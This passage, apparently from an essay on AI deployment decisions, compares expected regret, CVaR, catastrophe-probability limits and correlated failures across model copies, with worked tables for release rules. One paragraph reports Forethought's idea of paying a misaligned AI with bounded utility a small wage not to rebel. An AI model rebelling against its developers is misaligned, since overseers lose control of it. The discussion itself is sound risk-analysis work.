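Nordhaus points out that a heavy tail is not enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. In a simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to cᵏ, and utility falls like −c^(1−a), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite if k + 2 is greater than a, as with k = 1.5 and a = 2.5, and infinitely negative otherwise, as with k = 1 and a = 3.5. Nordhaus also finds the utility function unrealistic, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid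 however small the chance of a collision. And the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice between policies.

Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular mathematics. Nordhaus agrees that extreme events can be very important and offers a practical test for when they are. Suppose planners ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. They can repeat the analysis with a limit of one in 1,000 years, then one in 10,000. They have a workable policy if the distance settles down, but there is no best policy if it keeps growing.

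AI developers could likewise repeat their analysis while raising the largest loss they assume. For A and B, expected regret favours B up to 100,000 units and A above that. B's expected regret grows without limit as the assumed loss rises, but the decision changes only once, so developers who think the loss could well exceed 100,000 units don't need to know by how much.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

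A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units adds 1,000 units to expected regret, which is 100,000 times B's. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could therefore decide the result. Switching to a tail measure usually makes this worse, because cautious risk weighting gives such a disaster more weight than the mean does, and maximum loss doesn't account for its probability.

Clatterbuck and colleagues say some people ignore very small probabilities. A cut-off for doing so makes sense only if it applies to the total risk over all planned use, because the risk in each part depends on how analysts divide up the agent's work. With a cut-off of one in 100,000 per task, they would ignore B's risk on every task, even though the chance of catastrophe over a million tasks is 63%.

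Another response is to limit how much any outcome can count, good or bad. Forethought uses a utility function that can never exceed 1, so a huge gain is worth hardly more than a modest one. An AI system with this function would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought sees this as a possible safeguard, because developers could pay a misaligned system a small wage not to rebel. A limit is less attractive in a measure of the principal's losses, because a disaster that killed eight billion people could count as hardly worse than one that killed a billion.

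It also helps to ask what a probability is based on. Testers can look for evidence that B fails once in a million tasks, but nobody can support an estimate of one in a trillion for a disaster they have just imagined. That is a reason not to base the decision to release an agent on such an estimate alone, though it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero.

### One choice or millions of copies

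Thoma asks whether an AI agent should take the risks an individual in its position would take, or those that suit a designer responsible for many copies of it. If a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three, many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who has to decide 100 such cases at once can save 100 people for certain or 150 on average, and choosing the safe option seems too cautious when the risky one has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

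In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might reasonably stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200.

Thoma concludes that agents acting for individual users may need to be cautious, while those acting for designers should go by the average outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agents that represent their users, which should match the users' attitude to risk, and tools, for which the developer decides how much risk to accept. A user's attitude can't settle how much risk of catastrophe to accept, because most of the people at risk may not be users.

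Thoma's calculations assume that the cases are independent. If every copy of the rescue system relied on the same forecast, and the forecast was either right in every case or wrong in every case, the risky option would save 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. Repetition would not reduce the risk, because the designer would face the original gamble with 100 times as many lives at stake. The designer might then reasonably prefer to save 100 people for certain.

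Even a weak correlation makes a big difference. If σ² is the variance of one copy's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two copies, then for n copies

variance of the average loss = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.01, a million copies spread the risk only about as well as 100 independent ones. The next table shows total losses over 100 million tasks, assuming B could cause more than one catastrophe.

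| | A | B, independent failures | B, all copies fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Typical total loss | About 10 million | 0.8 to 1.2 million | 0 |
| Average of the worst one-in-a-million cases | About 10 million | About 1.5 million | 1 trillion |

If failures are independent, B is better on every row, and a designer who cares about the total loss can safely use the mean. But a designer could not detect a shared flaw from the mean or the tail of the losses on each task, because B's chance of failing on any one task is the same whether its failures are independent or shared. Copies of a model share their weights and therefore many of their flaws, so developers should measure the tail of the total loss.

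### Rules that combine measures

Suppose the developer plans a million tasks and can also use B with human approval for risky actions. The approval step reduces the benefit of each task by 0.05 units because of delays, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion. Using no agent gives up 0.5 units of benefit per task.

| Option | Expected regret per task | Chance of catastrophe over a million tasks |
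|---|---|---|
| B | 0.01 | 63% |
| B with approval | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| No agent | 0.5 | 0 |

One rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected regret among those that meet a limit on the probability of catastrophe. With a limit of 1%, B exceeds the limit, and B with approval has the lowest expected regret of the remaining options. Over 100 million tasks, however, B with approval would have a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the rule would select A.

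A defender of the mean can object that the limit may lose more than it saves. Approval loses 0.05 units per task and prevents about one catastrophe per million tasks, so it gives up about 50,000 units for each catastrophe it prevents. If the loss from a catastrophe really is 10,000 units, approval is a waste. If the developer still wants approval, the 10,000 figure is probably too low. This objection is a good reason to check the figure, but not to drop the limit, which also protects people if the figure is wrong.

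The limit treats nearly identical options differently, because an option with a 0.99% chance of catastrophe passes and one with a 1.01% chance fails. Buchak describes the same problem with precautionary rules for the environment, where a slight difference in expected harm can lead to a completely different policy. The limit also gives developers no reason to reduce the risk further once they have met it.

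A weighted sum of the mean and CVaR avoids the sharp edge. If the CVaR covers the worst one-in-a-million tasks, it is 10,000 for B, about 10 for B with approval, 1 for A and 0.5 for no agent. The best option depends on the weight that CVaR receives:

| Weight on CVaR | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0004% | B |
| 0.0004% to 0.55% | B with approval |
| 0.55% to 44% | A |
| Above 44% | No agent |

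B with approval is best over a more than 1,000-fold range of weights, so the developer doesn't need to choose the weight precisely. The tail fraction matters more. With a 5% CVaR, B would score better than A at every weight. A one-in-a-million CVaR avoids this, but it depends on failures that ordinary testing is unlikely to find.

A third rule gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe and considers expected regret only to break ties. It selects A, which has no chance of catastrophe and less regret than using no agent. But developers can rarely guarantee that a real agent has no chance of causing a catastrophe. If A had even a one-in-a-trillion chance, the rule would select no agent, at a loss of 0.4 units on every task. The rule violates continuity because no benefit could justify any increase in the probability of catastrophe. Developers could treat all sufficiently small probabilities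 as equal, but that brings back a limit, where a tiny difference in probability can change which option is selected.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The right measure depends partly on whether people can undo the agent's errors, how many decisions the agent makes, and how much they trust the probabilities.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Many decisions, none of which can do much lasting harm | Expected regret |
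| Serious but recoverable errors that occur often enough to measure | CVaR, with a tail fraction that the data can support |
| An irreversible error is possible on any of many tasks | Catastrophe probability over all planned use |
| Many copies could fail together | CVaR or catastrophe probability for the copies' total loss |
| Only a range of probabilities is credible | Highest expected regret or catastrophe probability in the range |
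| No credible probabilities, but people can control what the agent is able to do | Maximum loss |

The choice of measure also depends on its purpose. Training needs a measure that responds to errors the agent makes. Expected regret and CVaR with a fairly large tail fraction both do this. Maximum regret over situations is useful when developers can produce the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal. The probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe provides almost no signal for ordinary training.

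Training on a cautious measure doesn't guarantee a cautious agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* analyses agents that must stop when their resources run out. The principal may not face the same constraint, and this difference can make the agent more or less willing to take risks than the principal would like.

When developers compare two models, they can use the same tasks and the same scale of losses for both, so some errors in the scale will affect both models alike. Expected regret is a reasonable starting point, but developers should also publish the break-even loss, which is the loss from a catastrophe at which the two models have equal expected regret. If one model is better only when that loss is below 100,000 units, people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can see whether their disagreement changes which model is better.

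A decision to release a model needs an absolute standard, because the safer of two models may still be too dangerous to use. Developers should estimate the probability of catastrophe for the planned number of tasks and copies, including the chance of a shared flaw, and compare the upper end of the estimate with a limit they set in advance. If they can't bring it below the limit, they can restrict what the model can do until its maximum loss is tolerable, or not release it.
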